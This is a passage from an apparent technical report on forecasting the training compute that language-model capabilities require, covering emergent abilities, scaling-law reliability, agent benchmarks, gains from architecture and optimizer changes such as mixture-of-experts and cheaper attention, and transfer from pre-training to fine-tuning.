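The jump disappears on a logarithmic scale. Since −ln(p^10) is ten times −ln p, the direct law holds for the whole task with the same exponent as for a single step, but with a constant ten times as large. In practice, small scores are hard to measure. Distinguishing a score of 0.03% from zero takes thousands of questions, or many attempts at each, unless the forecaster can score the steps separately.

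### The dispute over emergent abilities

In their 2022 paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues documented tasks on which models stayed near chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. If small models all score the same, their scores can't be used to estimate how much compute a larger one would need. In response, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023) that how sudden the improvement looks depends heavily on how researchers grade the answers. A sharp jump under one measure can be a gradual rise under another, as in the ten-step example.

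Bhagia and colleagues' experiments include a clear case of this. The scores in their table come from a format in which the model never sees the options together. The researchers compute its loss on each possible answer and count the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists all the options and the model names a letter. Small models improved steadily with size in the first format but scored at about chance in the second. In the letter format, the 7B model's score rose rapidly around step 70,000 of its training, and the 13B model's around step 20,000. Given their batch sizes, both points correspond to about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, several times what the largest ladder run used.

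The format therefore determined whether progress looked sudden, which supports Schaeffer's view. But a user who needs the letter still gets nothing useful from a model until scores rise, and the ladder couldn't predict when that would happen. The researchers could forecast MMLU scores in this format to within half a point, but only by using data from the first half of the 7B run and the first quarter of the 13B run.

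A smoother measure may also fail to predict the task score. As a model grows, it can give the correct answer more probability and still choose wrongly if the probability of a wrong option rises even more. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account. It predicted scores better in the second stage but worse overall, because its values lie close together. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to a score of 83%, so a tiny error in the predicted loss greatly changes the predicted score.

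*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes sudden gains to thresholds in pre-training loss. Models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to get the same scores, so improvement begins at a certain loss rather than a certain size. On this account, emergence is real but partly predictable. The threshold is unknown until some model crosses it, but after that the loss law gives the compute with which a model of another size would cross it.

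The letter-format results only partly fit this account. By the ladder's formula, the two models had almost the same MMLU loss when their scores began to rise, but their later scores did not follow a single curve against loss. Forecasting depends mainly on whether a smoother measure exists and tracks the final score, which researchers have to check for each test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite work in which some sudden improvements remained under every measure tried.

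### How often the trends are regular

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had reported a simple relationship between loss and scores. They plotted the score on each test against loss on general text and checked whether the points followed a straight line after a simple transformation. The fit was close on only 18 tests (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

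Some of the other 61% may still be predictable. The researchers counted sudden rises as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate from the flat part of the curve, but a sudden rise can still follow an S-curve. They also used loss on general text, whereas Bhagia's first stage uses loss on the test's own answers. Even so, the 39% figure is a reason not to generalize from the small errors in the ladder studies, which used popular tests and sometimes dropped the noisy ones.

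The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between models. Researchers tested models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on questions about conversations. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach a good score at a higher loss than those trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4, but at a lower loss when it was measured on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tests that appeared in two separate studies, and the trends differed noticeably for three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study, which used fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in only one study, because the models in the other covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. A good fit in a published paper is therefore weak evidence that scores on the same test will scale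 smoothly with another developer's data and question format.

### Learning from existing models

Forecasters who can't train their own ladder of models can fit laws to models that others have released. This approach goes back to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected many models' scores on many tests and found the weighted combination of scores that best explains the differences between models. This combination, called the first principal component, accounts for about 80% of the variation. Forecasters can predict it from compute, then use an S-curve to convert it into a score on any one test. Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so predicting the combination from compute requires separate constants for each family of models.

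Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute, which is closer to a training requirement than the average score is. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated over 2,000 more. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-curve in the logarithm of pre-training compute, placed so that 98% of models fall below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 83% for following instructions (IFEval), 56% for MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% for difficult competition mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions (GPQA). These scores include the benefit of post-training, but the FLOP figure excludes the compute used for post-training.

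The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, with later models exceeding the old curve more often than intended. When they evaluated models released up to March 2026, the curve still held for most tests, and the mathematics boundary had moved up mainly at high compute.

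This is good evidence that new models rarely beat the boundary, but weaker evidence that the boundary is accurate. A curve that was far too high would have 100% of models below it, which is only two percentage points above the target. The study's other error measure penalizes curves that are too high only lightly. The main tests also covered only periods of a few months and the range of compute already in the data, so they did not test extrapolation to larger models.

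Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replace fixed formulas with a small neural network that predicts the rest of a model's score curve. Its inputs are the scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of text. They trained it on 144 public runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each evaluated on 66 tests. On new runs, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for S-curves fitted to average loss. The S-curves were given the true final loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

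The network also worked on larger models from other families, with up to 12 billion parameters. Its intervals, meant to contain 80% of outcomes, contained 77.6%. However, it uses results from the start of the run being predicted, while the S-curves use only the pattern from earlier runs. About 90% of the network's advantage came from using past scores with a flexible model, and 10% from the token probabilities. A developer can use it a fifth of the way through a run to predict whether the target is within reach, but can't use it to estimate how much training a task requires before training begins.

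### Longer tasks and agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands and editing files. The arithmetic of the ten-step task matters more for agents because their tasks can take many more steps. An agent that gets each of 50 necessary steps right 98% of the time completes 36% of its tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61%. Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, so their success rate may fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

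In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first compared forecasting methods on ordinary tests, using 38 models. They replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law, because many developers train past the compute-optimal point. They then fitted curves to older models and predicted the best scores of newer ones. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in points, which give large misses extra weight.

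| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through a rating based on users' preferences | 19.7 | 9.5 |

Release date gave the better forecasts on both two-step routes, probably because it also reflects improvements in methods. The test was small, with few leading models and some periods as short as two months.

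For agents, the researchers had to use release dates because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. They estimated when models would reach a score, not how much training it would require. On SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes faults in real software, they predicted that the best models would score 54% by January 2026 with a simple scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and instructions) and 87% with a carefully tuned one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored about 33% with the researchers' own scaffold and 62% with the best public one. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so an estimate of the training an agent task requires means little unless it also specifies the scaffold.

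Their 95% interval for when a tuned agent would reach 90% on SWE-bench ran from October 2025 to September 2027. Their interval for when one would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, compute would grow sixfold over the first interval and more than a thousandfold over the second. Better methods over the same years would increase effective compute even more.

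### How much error to allow

An error of a few points in a predicted score becomes a much larger error in the compute needed to reach it. The MMLU formulas give the size of this effect for a target of 55%:

| Error in predicted score | If the forecast was too low, divide the requirement by | If it was too high, multiply it by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 points | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 8 points | 16 | 38 |
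| 10 points | 31 | 130 |

The flatter the curve, the more an error in the score changes the estimated compute requirement. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a scene continues, an error of 4 points around a score of 80% changes the requirement about threefold. The effect grows quickly near the top of any S-curve, where even a lot of extra compute adds few points.

A developer with a fixed recipe and a test on which scores have already scaled smoothly can reasonably expect an error of 2 points when extrapolating to less than ten times the compute of existing runs. The estimate of the compute required is then uncertain by a factor of about two either way. When extrapolating over a factor of 100 or 200, the ladder's average error of 4 points makes that estimate uncertain by a factor of four or five, and its worst errors make it uncertain by a factor of 30 or more. Accuracy is also limited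 by the number of questions, since at a score of 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points on a test of 500 questions, compared with 0.4 on the much larger MMLU.

Someone forecasting other developers' models from public data should expect errors of about 10 points, and so allow for the compute estimate being off by a factor of at least 30 in either direction. If small models still score at chance and no smoother measure predicts the result, the runs show only that the task requires more compute than the largest amount tried. A forecaster should also date any estimate for mathematics, because later models have scored higher with the same pre-training compute.

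## How architecture and optimizer changes lower the requirement

Later models get higher scores from the same training compute partly because developers have improved the architecture and the optimizer, the procedure that uses each batch's errors to update the parameters. Some improvements reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, while others save little in small experiments but a lot in large runs.

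### The gain as a function of compute

Suppose an old method and a new one follow power laws above the same loss floor E:

old method: L − E = A₁·C^(−a)

new method: L − E = A₂·C^(−b)

An old run with compute C reaches a reducible loss of A₁·C^(−a). The new method reaches the same loss with compute C′, where A₂·C′^(−b) = A₁·C^(−a). Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

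f(C) = C/C′ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is constant. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute.

Because the exponents are small, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If b is 0.093, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 5% at every budget has a gain of 1.7. With the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, the same 5% reduction gives a gain of 1.3. Anyone converting a loss improvement into compute therefore has to say which curve they used.

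Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, introduced this function to replace the single number that earlier studies had used. They compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Their fits give a = 0.067 and A₁ = 39.7 for LSTMs, and b = 0.093 and A₂ = 86.2 for a modern Transformer, so

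f(C) = 0.00024 · C^0.28.

A Transformer needs 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 7 times. To match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, it needs 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 26 times. The gain grows by a factor of 1.9 with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's training compute.

One can also start from the Transformer's budget and calculate how much compute an LSTM would need to match the Transformer. This gain grows faster, in proportion to C^(b/a − 1), or about C^0.39, because the extra compute is measured along the LSTM's flatter curve. At 10²² FLOP, the gain is about 340 if the LSTM has that budget and about 3,200 if the Transformer has it.

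### What single components contribute

Gundlach and colleagues first took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or different version, and compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss they all reached.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
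| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Normalization rescales the numbers passing between the network's blocks to keep them in a manageable range. RMSNorm is a simplified version. Position encodings mark the order of the tokens. Activation functions are the simple nonlinear steps between matrix multiplications.

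Multiplying these individual gains overestimates their combined effect. A "Retro" Transformer used older versions of four components (activation, normalization, position encoding and schedule). The product of the individual gains implied that the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. This is likely because the components of a modern network work well together, so an older component lowers efficiency more there than in the design it came from.

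The size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 for the same four changes, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and 5.9 for the step from the LSTM. Estimates for single components also vary between studies. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues estimate 44% and cite two other estimates, one of 10% to 30% and one of 70%. They expect its benefit to depend on the length of the training texts, which was only 128 tokens in their runs. Multiplying a list of published gains will probably overstate what a developer gets from adopting all of them, but these experiments don't give a reliable correction factor.

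### From LSTMs to Transformers

To see whether gains grow with compute, the researchers trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text. They subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At 2.5, it was 29 times as efficient. (The rounded constants above give about 7 and 25.)

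The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The fitted LSTM curve reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 29 already seems to involve some extrapolation.

The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and a Transformer trained by plain gradient descent improved at about the same rate as one trained with AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the move to Transformers made the curve steeper, while later changes mostly shifted it. Droppo and Elibol's 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, although *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* had found in 2017 that architecture did not change the exponent.

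Over an extrapolation from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP, even the gap between 0.089 and 0.093 would nearly double the gain from the post-2017 changes. Treating that gain as constant is reasonable within the range of the experiments but less safe at the compute budgets of large models.

### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023. They combined their own result for the post-2017 components with a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, which they took from other studies.

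| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer with Kaplan's split of model size and data | 352 |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7 |
| Later components and mixture-of-experts layers | 2.6 |
| All changes | 3,360 |

The new architecture and the new split, whose gains both grow with compute, together account for a factor of 1,309. On a logarithmic scale, that is 88% of the total.

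The researchers derived the gain from the new split algebraically. They assumed Hoffmann's loss formula was correct, calculated the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule, and found the smallest compute that would reach the same loss with the best split. Their formula gives a gain of 1.1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. The mistake therefore wasted almost no compute at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but much more when developers applied his rule to larger budgets. It is uncertain how many developers did so.

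This calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants. With the corrected ones, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP falls from 3.7 to about 2.4. The total would stay the same, because the researchers fitted their Transformer curve to well-balanced runs and then subtracted the effect of Kaplan's split. A smaller gain from the split would therefore leave a larger gain from the architecture.

The extrapolation is a much bigger source of doubt. The largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is some 60,000 times larger. The LSTM curve must be extrapolated even further, because the published figures describe how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer with the 2023 budget. That is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred million times the largest LSTM run.

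Over such a distance, a small error in the LSTM exponent greatly changes the result. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding a measured loss fixed, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but many of those curves would contradict the experiments. The abstract Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 gives a total of 6,930, about twice the figure in the latest version of the study.

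Tuning could also bias the exponent. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each design and used one LSTM layer because two did worse at every size they tried. Better settings at larger sizes could make the LSTM curve steeper and shrink the gain.

The comparison shows fairly well that the Transformer's advantage grew within the range of small runs, but it shows only roughly how large the advantage was in 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from the results of published models, that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers and other omitted improvements could explain the remaining factor of 6.5. But 22,000 lies within their sensitivity range, so there may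 be no gap to explain.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Each Transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a small router calculates a score for every expert, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs. Adding experts gives the model more parameters, but the compute per token depends on how many experts run.

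Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2 model this way. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, it has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, and it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would have taken about 33 times as much. The compute-equivalent gain is much smaller than that, because the dense model would have reached a lower loss on the same data.

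In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) compared mixture-of-experts and dense designs with equal total parameters and training compute. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. Models with about 20% of their parameters active did best. At 2 billion parameters, mixtures beat the dense model when between 15% and 48% of their parameters were active.

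The results also give a rough estimate of the gain. Li and colleagues measured error in bits per character, a form of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The best 2-billion-parameter mixture's error was 0.0064 lower than that of a dense model with equal compute, and 0.0049 higher than that of one with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense models on a logarithmic scale gives a gain of about 1.4.

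At 7 billion parameters, the best mixture did relatively better on downstream tasks. On 12 of 16 listed tests, it beat a dense model trained with 1.9 times the compute, although many differences were only a point or two. The evidence fits the ceiling of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues adopted, but the gain measured in loss may be smaller.

To achieve this, the mixture needed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model, because it used fewer operations per token and both were trained with the same total compute. Li and colleagues therefore also trained mixtures on repeated data, so that both designs had the same amount of unique text. The mixtures still had a lower loss than the dense models, but the 7-billion-parameter mixture's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what random guessing gives. A developer short of text may therefore be unable to use all of the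 saving in compute.

Kimi K2 uses only 3% of its parameters per token, far below the 20% that Li and colleagues found best. Li and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, because a model must fit in memory, and varied how many were active. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2, instead fixed the compute per token and varied the number of experts. According to *Read on Kimi-K2*, more experts then consistently lowered the loss, so Moonshot used 384, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, with 8 active in each model. If memory is plentiful, extra experts add little computation and can still help.

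It is less clear whether the best share changes with model size. Li and colleagues found that roughly 20% was best at 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. An earlier study by Abnar and colleagues found that larger models should be sparser. Li and colleagues suspect that Abnar and colleagues trained their models too little, since they used a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP for models of up to 30 billion parameters. The largest models Li and colleagues trained have less than a hundredth of Kimi K2's parameters, so their results don't show what share is best at that size.

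Mixtures of experts reduce time and money by less than they reduce operations. Every expert has to be in memory during use, though each token uses only a few, and moving the parameters between parts of the chip can take longer than the arithmetic. In training, experts on different chips have to exchange tokens, and a chip whose experts receive few tokens sits idle. Li and colleagues included the dense models with about twice the compute partly to account for this less efficient use of hardware.

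### Cheaper attention

Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one. The computer stores the earlier tokens' contributions in a cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token of an answer, and this cache grows with the text. Newer designs reduce the number of comparisons, the size of the cache, or both.

| Attention | Treatment of earlier tokens | Training operations on long texts | Cache during use |
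|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Compares with all of them | Many | Large, grows with the text |
| Latent | Compares with all, but stores them in compressed form | Still many | Smaller, grows with the text |
| Sparse | Compares with a selected few | Far fewer | Grows with the text |
| Linear | Combines them into one fixed-size summary | Far fewer | Fixed size |

Hybrid models use different kinds of attention in different layers. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 69 layers of linear attention and 24 of latent attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Each linear layer has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. Each head keeps a single 128-by-128 matrix instead of a growing cache, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains. In K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot replaced the 24 latent layers with sparse attention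 layers, in which a small trained component called an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token. The other positions stay in the cache because a later token may need them.

How much training compute this saves depends on the length of the texts. There is almost nothing to save in a network 4,096 wide when texts are 1,024 tokens long, but at 131,072 tokens, comparisons between tokens add 267% to the operations counted by the 6ND rule. Each token at that length has about 65,000 earlier tokens on average. Comparing it with only 2,048 of them would reduce the added operations about 32-fold, from 267% to 8%, and total training compute would fall by a factor of 3.4, before counting the indexer's operations.

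*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, notes that developers can get good results on long texts after training mostly on short ones. If most of a model's pre-training uses short texts, more compute-efficient attention lowers the total training requirement by far less than that factor of 3.4.

The savings when running a model can be much larger. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi Linear, an earlier experimental model with a similar mix of layers, reduced memory use by up to 75% and produced text up to six times as fast when working with a million tokens. Such savings also reduce the resources needed for reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate its own training text. They don't change how much pre-training the model needs to reach a given loss.

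A different form of attention can also change the loss. Moonshot claims in *Kimi Linear* that its hybrid outperformed full attention in matched comparisons on short and long texts. If other developers confirm this, the design has a compute-equivalent gain beyond the operations it avoids. Latent attention, in contrast, mainly limits the quality lost by shrinking the cache. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that an earlier method, introduced in 2019, made models perform worse, and that later designs, including latent attention, recovered most of the difference.

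Some techniques make training faster and cheaper without changing the number of operations (FLOP) it requires. For example, FlashAttention, a program that computes ordinary attention with fewer transfers to and from memory, made some training set-ups about three times as fast.

### Optimizers

A better optimizer can lower the training requirement without changing the architecture, by getting more improvement from each batch. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which estimates how much a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. Adam and its variant AdamW also divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of its usual gradient size, so parameters with small gradients still get useful updates.

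Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It averages recent gradients into one matrix and adjusts that matrix so its independent directions all have about the same strength. Without this step, a few strong directions would dominate the update and the network would learn slowly from the weaker ones. The adjustment takes some extra matrix multiplications, but this added compute is spread over all the tokens in a batch.

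*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the model, says that the Muon optimizer substantially outperforms AdamW at equal compute and model size. Muon needs fewer tokens to reach a given level of performance, which mattered to Moonshot because good training text is limited. Muon also made large runs less stable, so Moonshot added QK-Clip, which limits the size of certain attention weights. For Kimi K3, Moonshot modified the optimizer again to update each attention head separately.

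Comparisons of optimizers are easy to get wrong, because any new method looks good against a poorly tuned one. For example, researchers long considered gradient descent far worse than Adam for Transformers, but a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues nearly closed the gap in some settings by using a small batch and high momentum, which carries more of each step over into the next. Gundlach and colleagues used similar settings and still measured the gain of 1.67 for AdamW. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up gradient descent with batches above 128 texts. Large runs need large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so an optimizer can help more in practice than in a small test.

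### Measuring a whole recipe at once

Developers usually change many things between successive models. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) puts the overall improvement in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2 at about 2.5 times. If that factor applied at K2's budget, K3's recipe could match K2 with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10²⁴.

Architecture accounts for only part of this gain. In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) attributes the gain to the new attention, connections between distant layers, a sparser mixture of experts that runs 16 of 896, and refined training and data recipes, without giving the share of each. If better data and training settings contributed a factor of 1.5, for example, the architecture contributed about 1.7. The overall gain is the developer's own measurement, but it includes interactions between the changes, which multiplying the results of separate ablations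 misses.

Raschka considers most of K3's new components to be ways of making inference, rather than training, more efficient. The exception is Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. They lower the loss slightly but add about 4% overhead to training and 2% to inference. They reduce the training requirement only if achieving the same reduction in loss without them would take more than 4% extra training.

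### Why the rate of progress depends on the baseline

When an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, efficiency can appear to improve every year even if nobody invents anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger Transformers until 2025. If the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold with scale during that time, a study using LSTMs as its baseline would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018.

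Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with steadily growing compute. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of dense Transformers, so the annual improvement over those is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with dense Transformers is useful to a developer who already has a dense Transformer.

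The size of the gain depends as much on the compute budget as on the baseline. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the researchers estimate that all progress since the LSTM amounts to a factor of about 20, compared with 3,360 at the 2023 budget. Someone training a small model has therefore gained much less from the same inventions than a large company has. Small experiments can also miss good ideas, since a method that looks no better than the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOP might be much better at 10²².

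A forecaster lowering an old estimate of a training requirement should therefore use a gain measured against the method in that estimate, at a similar budget. Dividing a modern Transformer's requirement by 3,360 would double-count improvements the Transformer already includes.

### Gains when compute stops growing

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues (2025) divided improvements into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which developers could still use if they could not get more chips. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Sanderson's group found modest gains of about 1.7× from components such as rotary encoding and layer normalization. Sanderson's group put the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers at 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and suggested that it grows with scale.

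Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested algorithms that kept reappearing in successive families of models and that the team had the resources to implement, which ruled out a full mixture-of-experts model. The team classified them partly from the literature, for example by noting which algorithms appeared only in the largest models. This evidence is indirect, because developers may avoid a method in small models for reasons such as complexity or memory. Gundlach's comparison of modern and Retro Transformers tests the classification more directly, and its nearly parallel curves support putting the common components in the compute-independent group.

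*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Hoffmann's split between model size and data, have together lowered the training requirement by a factor of perhaps 10. This includes a factor of 2 to 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for the components Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2 for everything they left out. The estimate excludes better data and longer texts, and comes from someone who claims no expertise in training language models.

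Whether progress would continue without more compute also matters in a debate about automated research. If AI systems took over improving algorithms, progress might speed up even with a fixed stock of chips, a scenario some writers call a software intelligence explosion. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Past efficiency gains came while training budgets were rising. If larger budgets produced part of each gain, estimates of r from that period are too high for a period of constant compute.

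Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but argues that the error is probably small. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching this smaller model with the 2025 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the corrected gain is 2.5-fold. The bias is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two years.

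The slope of the LSTM comparison shows roughly how large this bias is for an unusually scale-dependent invention. If the invention's gain grows as C^0.39, a thousandfold increase in compute after its discovery inflates the measured gain about 15-fold, and a threefold increase inflates it 1.5-fold. If compute triples every year but the company remeasures every three months, the factor is only 1.1, because the invention becomes part of the new baseline after each measurement and later growth in its gain no longer counts as progress.

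Davidson's conclusion depends on his guess that companies compare each recipe with a recent one, so it doesn't support estimates that use a baseline many years old. He asks companies to publish how their new algorithms perform at the previous year's budget, which would show directly how much of each gain came from the extra compute.

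## Fine-tuning, prompting and tools

Better architectures reduce the compute needed to train a model from scratch. A developer who already has a trained model can often lower the training requirement for a particular task with far less compute by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on that task), changing the prompt, or connecting the model to tools such as a calculator. All three methods depend on how much of what the model learned in pre-training carries over to the new task.

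### How much data pre-training replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this for programs written in Python. They trained some Transformers on Python alone and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. Suppose a pre-trained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python, and an untrained model of the same size needs D_E characters to reach the same loss. The difference, D_T = D_E − D_F, is the effective data transferred, meaning the amount of extra Python that pre-training was worth. When Python was scarce, it followed the formula

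D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. (These exponents have nothing to do with the α and β of the Chinchilla formula.) For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

1. 300,000^0.18 is 9.7.
2. 40,000,000^0.38 is 774.
3. Multiplying both by 19,000 gives 142 million characters.

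Pre-training therefore helped the model as much as adding about 475 times the Python data used in fine-tuning would have. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 off their measured curves for the same case, so the formula is accurate here only to within about a factor of two.

Making the model ten times as large multiplies the transfer by 2.4, while fine-tuning on ten times as much Python multiplies it by only 1.5. A tenfold larger model therefore increases transfer about as much as a hundredfold larger fine-tuning set. Because D_T grows slowly with D_F, the multiple shrinks as fine-tuning data increase, from 475 with 300,000 characters to 72 with 3 million.

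Pre-training on data closer to the task transfers more. When half of the pre-training text was code in other languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed the same. In the example, this raises the transfer from 142 million characters to 546 million.

These savings don't include the compute used for pre-training, which is reasonable for someone who downloads a finished model. But the pre-training text in these experiments came to 24 billion characters, about 170 times the amount of Python it replaced in the example. Even if training from scratch took ten passes over the Python, pre-training would use more compute than it saved. Pre-training is worthwhile when Python is scarce or when many tasks share the same pre-trained model.

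### When transfer stops helping

The formula holds only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime. They estimated how much Python a model of a given size would need to come within about 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited Python, and set the regime's upper limit at a tenth of that amount. Above that limit, pre-training helps less and can even hurt. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models of about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch. Some small pre-trained models still did worse than models trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times the amount of Python estimated to bring them within 1%.

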